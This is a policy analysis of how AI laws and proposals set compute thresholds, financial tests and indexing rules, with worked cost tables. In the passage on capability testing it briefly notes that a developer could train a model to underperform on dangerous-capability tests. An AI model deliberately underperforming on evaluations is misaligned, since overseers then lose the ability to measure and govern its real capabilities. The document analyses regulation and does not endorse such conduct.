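Revenue and spending tests solve part of the problem. They can spare small developers heavy duties when compute gets cheap, which a FLOP threshold alone cannot do. They don't address capable models trained below the threshold, and most of them are lenient toward companies that have raised a lot of money but earned little.

Nearly every law and proposal with a revenue or spending test also requires developers to meet the compute threshold, so adding the test can only shorten the list of developers covered. This can reduce over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. Casper and colleagues proposed a scheme in which meeting either a cost or a compute threshold triggers the duties. This scheme would lengthen the list, but no legislature has adopted it.

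### What cheaper compute does to each test

When compute rental prices fall, a FLOP threshold starts to cover developers with smaller budgets, such as the company with $60 million to spend in the earlier worked example.

A minimum cost for the training run has the opposite effect. If a law applies only to runs that cost more than $100 million, cheaper compute lets a developer use more FLOP before the law applies. The next table shows a law with both conditions, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, for H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

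| Rent per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100M buys | FLOP at which the law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.95 (late November 2026) | $207M | 4.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $140M | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.42 | $100M | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70M | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 (severe glut) | $35M | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

At rental prices above $1.42 an hour, the $100 million condition has no effect, because any run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million. Below $1.42, a run must use more than 10^26 FLOP to cost that much, so the effective compute threshold rises as rental prices fall.

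Better training methods make this worse. In year 3 of the worked example, a $99 million run uses about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the resulting model is as capable as a year-0 model trained on about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but the law does not apply to the newer model.

A revenue test does not depend on the price of the run. A company that earns $600 million a year is above a $500 million threshold whether its run cost $200 million or $35 million. A test on the developer's total AI spending depends partly on compute prices, because compute makes up much of that spending. If chip rents halve, the company's spending drops towards the threshold or below it, unless it uses the savings to buy more compute.

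### Putting a price on the run

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined a compute threshold with a spending threshold, as the table shows. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud compute when training began. For a company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

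Using a market price gives the same compute cost whether a developer owns or rents its chips. Otherwise, a developer that owns its chips could report only their depreciation, which might be half the rental cost. But the bill did not say which chip or which kind of contract the average should include. For H100s in 2026 the ambiguity would not have mattered, because a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic cost more than $100 million at every rent given earlier.

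SB 1047's $100 million cost condition could have mattered for newer chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP on B200s would have cost about $64 million at the March 2026 low and $264 million in late November. If two developers had trained identical models at those two times and calculated the cost from B200 rental prices, SB 1047 would have covered only the later model. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic on H100s at $2 an hour would also have stayed under the threshold, at $70 million.

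Revenue and spending tests do not address the objection Newsom raised in his veto message. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used the same figures, 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. It also covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A model distilled from a covered model came under the Act if its own compute cost more than $5 million, which at late-November rents buys about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s, a fortieth of the main threshold. This distillation clause addressed under-inclusion directly, but New York dropped it when it switched to California's definitions in 2026.

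### Tests on the developer's revenue

SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, has no condition on the cost of a training run. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois also require these large developers to keep their ownership and business filings with state agencies up to date.

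This fits the aim of sparing smaller companies. If a glut cut the cost of 10^26 FLOP to $35 million, a start-up that crossed the threshold would have only the basic reporting duties.

Revenue is a poor measure of a model's danger, and the revenue condition takes effect late. A company that releases its first successful product in February has no qualifying revenue until the following January, regardless of what its model can do. But the state laws count all kinds of revenue. If the oil company Aramco, which has trained one model above 10^25 FLOP, trained another above 10^26, its oil sales would make it a large developer from the start.

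The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Companies below that line would have had none of the draft's duties on frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the same two members introduced in July as H.R. 9925, removes the revenue condition from the lowest tier and adds two higher tiers.

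| Tier | Condition besides 10^26 FLOP, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports when it deploys a model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50M and at least $1B in AI development spending | A published risk framework; a yearly independent audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
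| Very large | Revenue above $5B and at least $10B in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The commerce secretary can order a frontier developer in any tier to suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

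The bill's test responds faster than the states' because it is applied on the first day of every month and covers the previous 36 months. A company that becomes large has 90 days to publish its framework, or until a year after enactment if that is later. The $1 billion spending threshold is the harder condition to meet. At $141 million a year, MiniMax would spend about $420 million on research compute over three years, and Z.ai would spend about $650 million, so on compute alone neither would be a large developer even if it crossed 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was five times the threshold.

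Whether a developer buys or rents its chips may also affect whether it meets the spending test. The bill counts money "attributable to" AI development and training, whether the company treats it as an operating expense or an investment. On a natural reading, that includes buying a cluster for training. The 32,500 H100s needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would cost about $1.5 billion to buy and install, which is enough on its own to pass the spending threshold. Renting them for the same run would cost $207 million at late-November prices.

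### Should the law regulate developers instead of models?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), AI policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan make the general case for regulating developers rather than individual models above a compute threshold. Under their proposal, legal duties would apply to the companies that build the most powerful AI, identified by something like their yearly spending on AI research.

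One argument for revenue and spending tests is that training compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability. GPT-5 is an example, since OpenAI did not become a smaller or less important developer by training a model that may have used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Their other main reason is that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves between releases, such as how well it protects its models from theft and what it does with unreleased ones. A duty that begins when a particular model is released comes too late to address this risk. Lawmakers have started to accept the point. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 would let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a dangerous model.

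Spending is no better than compute as a measure of danger. A carmaker could spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software without training any general-purpose model. This is presumably why the bills and state laws that use a financial test also keep a FLOP threshold.

Revenue and spending are also harder to measure than FLOP. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of an engineer's time at a large technology company went to AI research rather than other work. Companies can also split their activities between subsidiaries, so the tests have to combine the figures of related firms. The FRONTIER Act's wording for this looks faulty. It defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary", which read literally leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly.

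The most serious objection to revenue and spending tests is that a developer can be small by every financial measure and still train a powerful model. A spending test works only if dangerous models stay expensive to train, and cheaper compute and better methods both make that less likely.

### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's complaint

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that puts the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A developer would have to meet that condition and one of two financial ones:

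- more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation
- more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter statement of the same plan, says the rules "should apply only" to models and companies above these lines. Only companies that meet the test would have to publish risk reports every six months, engage independent evaluators and maintain a security programme.

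A financial condition lets a legislature lower the FLOP threshold without covering the start-ups and academics that Heim and Koessler worried about. Anthropic's test would cover GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI easily meets the financial condition. It would miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro if the estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is right, whatever DeepSeek earns. Anthropic acknowledges that the FLOP needed for dangerous models may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

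David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the proposal would hurt small companies. On 17 October 2026 he wrote on X that an Anthropic-written bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley"; 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation, Sacks asked, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that takes his side. He called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to shut out its competitors.

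OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a South Korean article, quotes Sacks as saying that a 10^25 FLOP threshold had the practical effect of "sweeping in as many smaller models and companies as possible", and that a start-up or other business that fine-tunes an open model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he pointed out that the leading models are at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms.

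None of these accounts mentions the financial condition, which answers most of the complaint under the published framework. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending is exempt whether it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP or 10^27, and it would still be exempt if it fine-tuned somebody else's model. Freedom Bunker itself reports that Anthropic responded similarly to earlier accusations of regulatory capture, pointing to the exemptions for smaller developers in laws it supported.

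Sacks, however, was attacking the draft bill, which is separate from the framework. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes all or much of his statement. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson also said the draft was aligned with the framework. If the draft's definition of a covered developer includes the financial condition, Sacks is wrong about start-ups. Otherwise he is right, and the company's description of the draft is misleading. Cimino answered four criticisms in his statement, none of them about the burden on small firms.

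Even under the framework, part of the complaint still holds for larger businesses that adapt open models. The framework doesn't specify whether fine-tuning a 10^25 model counts as "developing" one, and it has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. A software company with $600 million in AI-derived revenue might therefore face the full set of duties after a cheap modification. The framework also doesn't define AI-derived revenue, so it is unclear how much a company should count when it adds an AI assistant to an existing subscription.

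Sacks's use of "eventually" in his October post has some basis, as the $500 million line is adjusted for inflation but not for growth in the AI business. If AI revenue keeps rising, more companies will pass the line each year, and the 10^25 condition will exclude few of them because reaching it costs only $21 million on rented H100s. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still a large exaggeration, since most start-ups never earn $500 million a year. But Anthropic's test has no intermediate tier, so a growing company would take on all the duties at once.

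Sacks's comparison with 10^27 FLOP is plausible but hard to verify, because the largest public estimate of a model's training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4. A law with a threshold of 10^27 would cover no model with a public estimate, and regulators would rely on laboratories to report which of their models had crossed it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that Sacks was answering, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the law to cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, which is also the purpose of revenue and spending tests. The article gives no revenue or spending figure. It reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, would leave an agency to set the thresholds,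 and proposes no values.

### A newcomer with money and little revenue

Suppose a new company has raised $2 billion from investors and earned $10 million in total. It trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on rented H100s. That takes about 84 million GPU-hours, which would cost $42 million at the severe-glut rent of $0.50 an hour and $249 million at the late-November rent of $2.95.

The company also has to pay for experiments. If its final run takes the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, its research compute costs a total of about $190 million to $440 million in the glut and $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion at late-November rents. The table assumes that the company sells its model in every jurisdiction listed.

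| Rule | In a severe glut | At late-November 2026 rents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Outside the law | All duties |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Outside the law | All duties |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Great American AI Act draft | Outside the law | Outside the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
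| Anthropic's framework | Outside the law | All duties, if it spends more than $1B in a year |

The EU Act treats the newcomer the same way at both prices because it has no financial test. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have covered it only while compute was expensive. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover it at both prices but impose only light obligations.

The newcomer is treated lightly because of the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition. At late-November rents it spends more than $1 billion in 36 months, but the Act also requires $50 million in revenue for a developer to count as large. Joining the two conditions with "or", as Anthropic does, would move the newcomer up a tier. In a compute glut this change would make no difference, because the newcomer would meet neither condition.

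The government might not know that a company in the lowest tier exists. Only large developers have to register, and a transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A newcomer that trained a frontier model and used it only for its own research would not have to report anything until it had a critical safety incident. The commerce secretary could order it to stop, for 45 days at first, but only with evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying the order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Very large developers have an independent verifier that must alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding such a risk, but the newcomer would not have one.

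Companies like the newcomer have existed. Inflection AI reached the EU threshold in 2023 as a start-up. That year Anthropic, whose revenue was still small, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, less than half the spending threshold it now proposes. Neither company is known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP at the time. In a compute glut, a start-up could train one for about a tenth of what Anthropic spent in 2023.

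## How could a threshold be indexed or updated?

Officials can revise a threshold when they judge that it is no longer appropriate, or a law can tie it to a measured quantity, such as the price of compute or the size of the largest known training run, so that it changes automatically. The laws in force all leave changes to officials or legislators. An automatic rule could greatly raise or lower the threshold, depending on its design. Starting from 10^25 FLOP in 2024, three plausible rules would give thresholds of about 10^23, 4 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028.

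### Revision by officials

#### The EU's power to amend 10^25

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the governments, objects within three months. Either can double that period.

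The clause sounds like a duty, but it sets no date or review interval, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary. It gives two reasons for a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the threshold. The phrase "state of the art" suggests raising it. When negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25, so the threshold was about a fifth of that. Grok 4 took ten times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, and the same fraction of its compute would be 10^26, the American figure.

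In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision with a rebuttal mechanism, though providers can already contest the presumption when they notify the Commission. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider reform of EU digital rules.

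In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays a news report on an internal note. The note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, but it was unclear whether that ruled them out for 2026. Bertuzzi wrote that by 9 April experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

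The reform of digital rules left the threshold unchanged. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the reform changed. Article 51 has no such mark and still gives the threshold as 10^25.

The Commission could now ask its scientific panel for advice on updating the threshold. The panel's 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, advise on matters including model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the panel's first areas of work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The compute threshold is not on that list, but members can propose further topics. A new figure adopted in December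 2026 could not take effect before March 2027.

#### California's yearly recommendations

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. Under the state's usual calendar, a bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, so the first recommendation could affect the law about a year after the department makes it. New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their own statutes and would have to amend them separately.

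The law favours simple definitions that can be applied early and verified by outsiders. A FLOP count fits these criteria better than a capability test, so the department is more likely to recommend changing the number of FLOPs than replacing FLOPs with another measure.

#### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July 2026, lets the under secretary of commerce for AI security raise, but not lower, the 10^26 threshold and the bill's revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. At least every two years, the under secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with reasons. A new figure takes effect no sooner than 180 days after its final publication and applies only to obligations that arise later.

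The criteria do not fit this one-way power. The under secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest. The bill lists what to take into account:

- advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency
- changes in the cost of developing and training models
- inflation
- the likely effect on the companies with the heavier duties

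In the earlier worked example, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP needs only 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. If that capability presents a catastrophic risk, the threshold should be lower under the criteria, but only Congress, not the under secretary, could lower it from 10^26.

The restriction gives companies certainty, because no official can bring a developer under the Act by changing the threshold. But it also means that officials cannot undo a mistaken increase. An under secretary who raised the threshold in October 2025, when one-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour, could not have reversed the decision when rents reached nearly $3 the following August.

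Two years is also a long time between reviews in this field. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows 25-fold in that time. Anthropic proposes a review at least once a year, with input from industry, academia and civil society. Casper and colleagues wanted one every three or six months.

Section 3(f) also contains a drafting slip. It refers to the threshold in "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the bill numbers its definitions rather than lettering them. The meaning is clear enough, because l is the twelfth letter and paragraph 12 defines a frontier model.

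### Holding the dollar cost constant

An index on cost keeps the price of reaching the threshold the same:

T = B ÷ c

T is the threshold in FLOP, B a fixed budget and c the cost of one FLOP. In early 2024, 10^25 FLOP on H100s cost about $20 million at a rent of $2.85 an hour. With B set at $20 million, the threshold follows the rent:

| H100 rent per hour | When | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
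| $8.00 | 2023, height of the shortage | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| $2.85 | Early 2024 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| $1.70 | October 2025 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| $2.95 | Late November 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| $0.50 | Severe glut | 5.7 × 10^25 |

Small changes in rental prices would determine whether some real training runs reach the threshold. A run of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would be below the threshold at October 2026's transaction price of $2.74 and almost exactly on it at November's $2.95.

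The choice of chip matters even more. If the law used B200 rents, the same $20 million would buy 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the March 2026 low and 7.6 × 10^24 in late November, a fourfold drop in less than nine months.

A law could smooth this out by averaging rents over several years or by using the purchase price of chips, which moves more steadily. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, as in the older hardware trend, the threshold would reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% growth a year, it would reach 4.9 × 10^25. Adjusting the $20 million for inflation of 3% a year would raise either figure by another 13%.

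An indexed threshold needs a price series that regulators can trust. Rents for large clusters are mostly private, and the companies that publish indexes sell their data to people who trade in compute. S&P Global Energy's new price assessments may help. The rule would also have to specify the numerical precision, since a developer can cut its cost per operation by about half by training in 8-bit.

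A cost index does not measure what a model can do. In year 3 of the earlier worked example, a company could match the original 10^26 model for $1.9 million, but the index would by then have raised the threshold, leaving the company's model even further below it.

### Keeping a fixed distance from the largest run

A threshold can also follow the leading developer:

T = M ÷ r

Kumar and Manning call a threshold "frontier-connected" if it is set a chosen distance below the compute of the largest training run to date. In their example, the regulator looks up that run's compute at the start of a three-month period, and the rules cover any model that a developer trains in that period with more than a tenth of that amount, including one that exceeds the previous largest run.

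They forecast how many new models such a rule would catch each year from 2025 to 2028:

| Distance from the largest run | Median per year | Range of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 | 6–8 | 2–17 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| Within a factor of about 32 | 20–24 | 11–55 |

By contrast, their medians for the fixed 10^25 threshold imply about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff would find a steady 15 or so easier to plan for.

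The steadiness comes partly from the assumptions, however. Kumar and Manning measure every model against the year's largest and assume, as in their forecast for fixed thresholds, that models within a factor of ten of it use about 90% of training compute. The growth rate of total training compute therefore doesn't affect the count, but the largest run's share of it does. If these models average 40% of the largest run's size, there would be about 22 of them when the largest run takes 10% of training compute, and four or five when it takes half. The historical counts for 2020 to 2023 varied more than the forecast, at 7, 19, 16 and 11.

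The rule's weak point is that one company sets the threshold for everyone. Without xAI's models, the largest run with a public estimate would be Claude Opus 4's, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a one-tenth threshold would be 1.5 × 10^25. Grok 4 raises it to 5 × 10^25, although it was not markedly better than its rivals. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, would still be above the threshold, but a new run only a third larger than Grok 4's would exempt it without making it any safer. A developer could even exempt its own smaller models by training one model with far more compute than it needed.

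A regulator could base the threshold on several developers' training runs, so that one very large run would hardly change it. The largest public estimates for xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have a median of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that median, 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The threshold also depends on whether M is the largest training run of the current year or the largest ever. Kumar and Manning define their threshold by the largest model to date, but for 2024 they use GPT-4o, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the 5 × 10^25 used for Gemini Ultra the year before. A threshold based on the current year's largest run can fall when leading developers train smaller models, while one based on the largest run ever can only rise.

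Whether a relative threshold makes sense depends, as they point out, on where the risk comes from. It suits a law meant to address unprecedented abilities, since those appear first in the most advanced models. If the concern is a particular ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, a relative threshold is unsuitable because that ability is no less harmful once better models exist.

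### Holding capability constant

If the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, the threshold has to fall as training methods improve:

T = T₀ ÷ eⁿ

T₀ is the starting threshold, e is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and n is the number of years. The same rule is sometimes stated in terms of "effective compute", which keeps the threshold fixed and instead multiplies the FLOP count by the efficiency gain since the base year. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year counts as 10^25 effective FLOP.

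The result depends heavily on e, for which estimates run from 3 to 60. Over four years, the threshold falls as follows:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold after four years, from 10^25 | Cost of such a run at $2.95 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.2 × 10^23 | about $260,000 |
| 6× | 7.7 × 10^21 | about $16,000 |
| 16× | 1.5 × 10^20 | about $320 |

Even the slowest of these rates would lower the EU's threshold for systemic risk almost to 10^23, the figure at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose, so by 2028 nearly every general-purpose model would face the strictest duties. At the sixfold rate, the two thresholds would have met after about two and a half years.

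The equation of Ho and colleagues, C = k × log F + b, gives a way to calculate the threshold. For a fixed capability C*, it becomes:

F* = exp((C* − b) ÷ k)

Each year, a regulator would estimate the quality of the best methods, b, and solve for the updated threshold, F*. Uncertainty about k, which measures how much extra compute raises capability, compounds over the years. If two regulators start with the same threshold, but one changes it threefold a year and the other sixfold, their thresholds will be 16-fold apart after four years.

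A single efficiency rate also treats all developers as if they used the best methods, so a university group with inefficient methods would cross the threshold with a weak model. The regulator could avoid this by calculating each model's effective compute separately, but it would have to measure the model's capability first, so the developer could not know before training whether the law would apply. Developers would also resist publishing their models' effective compute, because anyone who could compare it with the actual FLOP would know how good their methods were.

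The threshold may not need to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient, because the danger posed by a given capability can change. If hospitals and banks fix the security holes that a 2024 model could find, that model becomes less harmful. The danger can also grow if attackers become more numerous or better at using existing models.

### Testing capability instead of counting FLOP

A legislature could drop the conversion and cover any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities. The EU's law already works this way. Article 51(1) puts a model in the strictest class if it has high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that it does. Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the number. If these are among the criteria the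 Commission gave low priority in February, it chose to review the compute threshold before the capability measures that the threshold stands in for.

The FRONTIER Act requires capability assessments only after a developer has crossed 10^26 FLOP and the financial thresholds, so it does not require them for capable models below those thresholds. A large developer must identify its own risk thresholds and assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk.

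Tests still have the drawbacks that make FLOP counts attractive to lawmakers. They come too late to secure a training run, they go out of date, and a developer can choose favourable ones or train a model to underperform on them. Failing to find an ability also does not prove the model lacks it.

A regulator with its own evaluators can reduce the problem of favourable tests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, can run its own evaluation of a model when the provider supplies insufficient information.

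Someone still has to decide which models to test. A low FLOP threshold could identify them, with a standard test as the only duty. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2 million to reach on H100s at late-November rents, the number of tests would grow quickly. Kumar and Manning count 19 models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2023, when four were above 10^25.

### The same threshold under three rules

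The next table applies the rules to the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, starting in 2024. The constant-cost column uses the older hardware trend, and the constant-capability column uses the slowest estimate of efficiency growth, threefold a year. The frontier rule sets the threshold at a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run, so that it equals 10^25 in 2024. The size of the largest run is uncertain, so this rule has two columns, one assuming fivefold growth a year and the other using public estimates.

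| Year | Constant cost | Constant capability | Frontier, fivefold growth | Frontier, public estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^27 | not yet known |
| 2028 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^27 | not yet known |

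The fivefold column is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast. In their median case, three models exceed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028 and none exceeds 10^29, so a fifth of the largest run would be between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

By public estimates, 13 developers have trained a model above 10^25. A threshold indexed to constant cost would still cover eight of them in 2026, but not Nvidia, Alibaba, Huawei, Aramco or Inflection AI. Mistral, at 2.1 × 10^25, would be just above that threshold in 2026 and fall below it in 2027. France wanted roughly this outcome. A threshold indexed to constant capability would cover all 13 and add at least DeepSeek and Moonshot. The frontier rule would cover only xAI and Anthropic on public estimates, or only xAI if the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year.

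A constant-cost rule raises the threshold as compute gets cheaper, to protect small developers, while a constant-capability rule lowers it as methods improve, to track danger. By 2028 the two thresholds are about 310-fold apart, and no single number can serve both aims. A compromise halfway between them on a logarithmic scale would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2028. It would cover companies that spend about $4 million on a run and miss models that match those of 2024 with a tenth of the compute. A law that exempts small companies by revenue or spending, as Anthropic's framework does, can let the FLOP threshold fall because it no longer needs that threshold to protect them.

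The frontier rule limits the regulator's workload, but it exempts every model far enough behind the leader, however capable that model is in absolute terms.

### Certainty against adaptability

Developers reserve chips and raise money months before a run starts, so they need to know which threshold will apply when it ends. The frontier rule gives them that certainty if M means the largest run to date, because the threshold never falls and no developer comes under the law by surprise. The constant-capability rule follows danger most closely but gives developers the least legal certainty, because its threshold falls over time. A developer that planned a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, when the threshold was 3.3 × 10^24, would be above the 2026 threshold if the run took place that year.

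A law can soften this by applying the threshold in force on the day a run begins. Otherwise, a 90-day run would often span two of the three-month periods that Kumar and Manning describe. The start date also matters for older models if the threshold is indexed to constant capability. Falcon 180B, trained in 2023 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, exceeds the 2026 threshold, but it used 2023 methods and is not dangerous by the standard the rule is meant to maintain.

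Legislators could also write a schedule into the statute, for example by dividing the threshold by three each January. Companies could plan years ahead, and the regulator would need no data. But the schedule would depend on a guess about how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency actually improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be 16 times too high after four years, and correcting it would require the slow procedures that an automatic rule is supposed to replace.

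### Who knows the largest run?

The frontier rule depends on the training compute of the largest models, which companies keep secret. A fifth of the largest public estimate, for Grok 4, is 10^26 FLOP. A fifth of David Sacks's figure for the leading models is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a fifth of the training compute that the fivefold trend implies for September 2026 is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The European Commission is better placed than outsiders to find out how much compute providers use for training. The AI Act requires providers to document this figure, and Article 91 lets the Commission demand documentation, as Mondaq explains. The Commission first used this power on 29 August 2026, to ask about safety, security and copyright. A request for FLOP figures would be simple by comparison, and the Commission can fine a provider for a false answer. American states have less information, since a transparency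 report under SB 53 need not state the training compute.

Publishing the threshold would reveal the size of the largest run, however. If the law sets the threshold at a fifth of that run and the regulator announces 6 × 10^26, any competitor can multiply by five. The regulator could round the threshold to a coarse scale, such as 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 10^27, and lose little, because the choice of a fifth is arbitrary.

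The other rules need less information from the companies. A constant-cost rule uses market prices. A constant-capability rule uses public benchmark scores, but k and b are estimated from models whose compute is known, and the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their compute figures. An efficiency estimate based on open models may be wrong for closed ones.

### What a glut or a price rise does to each rule

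In a severe glut, with H100s at $0.50 an hour, the constant-cost threshold would be 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. By public estimates, only xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have trained a model that large. The other developers would become exempt just as many more of them could afford a powerful run, and they would be covered again when rents recovered. If rents instead went back to $8 an hour, a run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would come under the law without any change in the model.

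Chip rents don't directly change the frontier threshold, but they do affect the number of models above it. In a glut caused by weak demand, the leading laboratories might stop training larger models while cheap chips let others catch up, and more than the usual 15 models a year would exceed the threshold. In Kumar and Manning's 2024 figures, where the largest run is only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a median of 31 models exceed one-tenth of that run.

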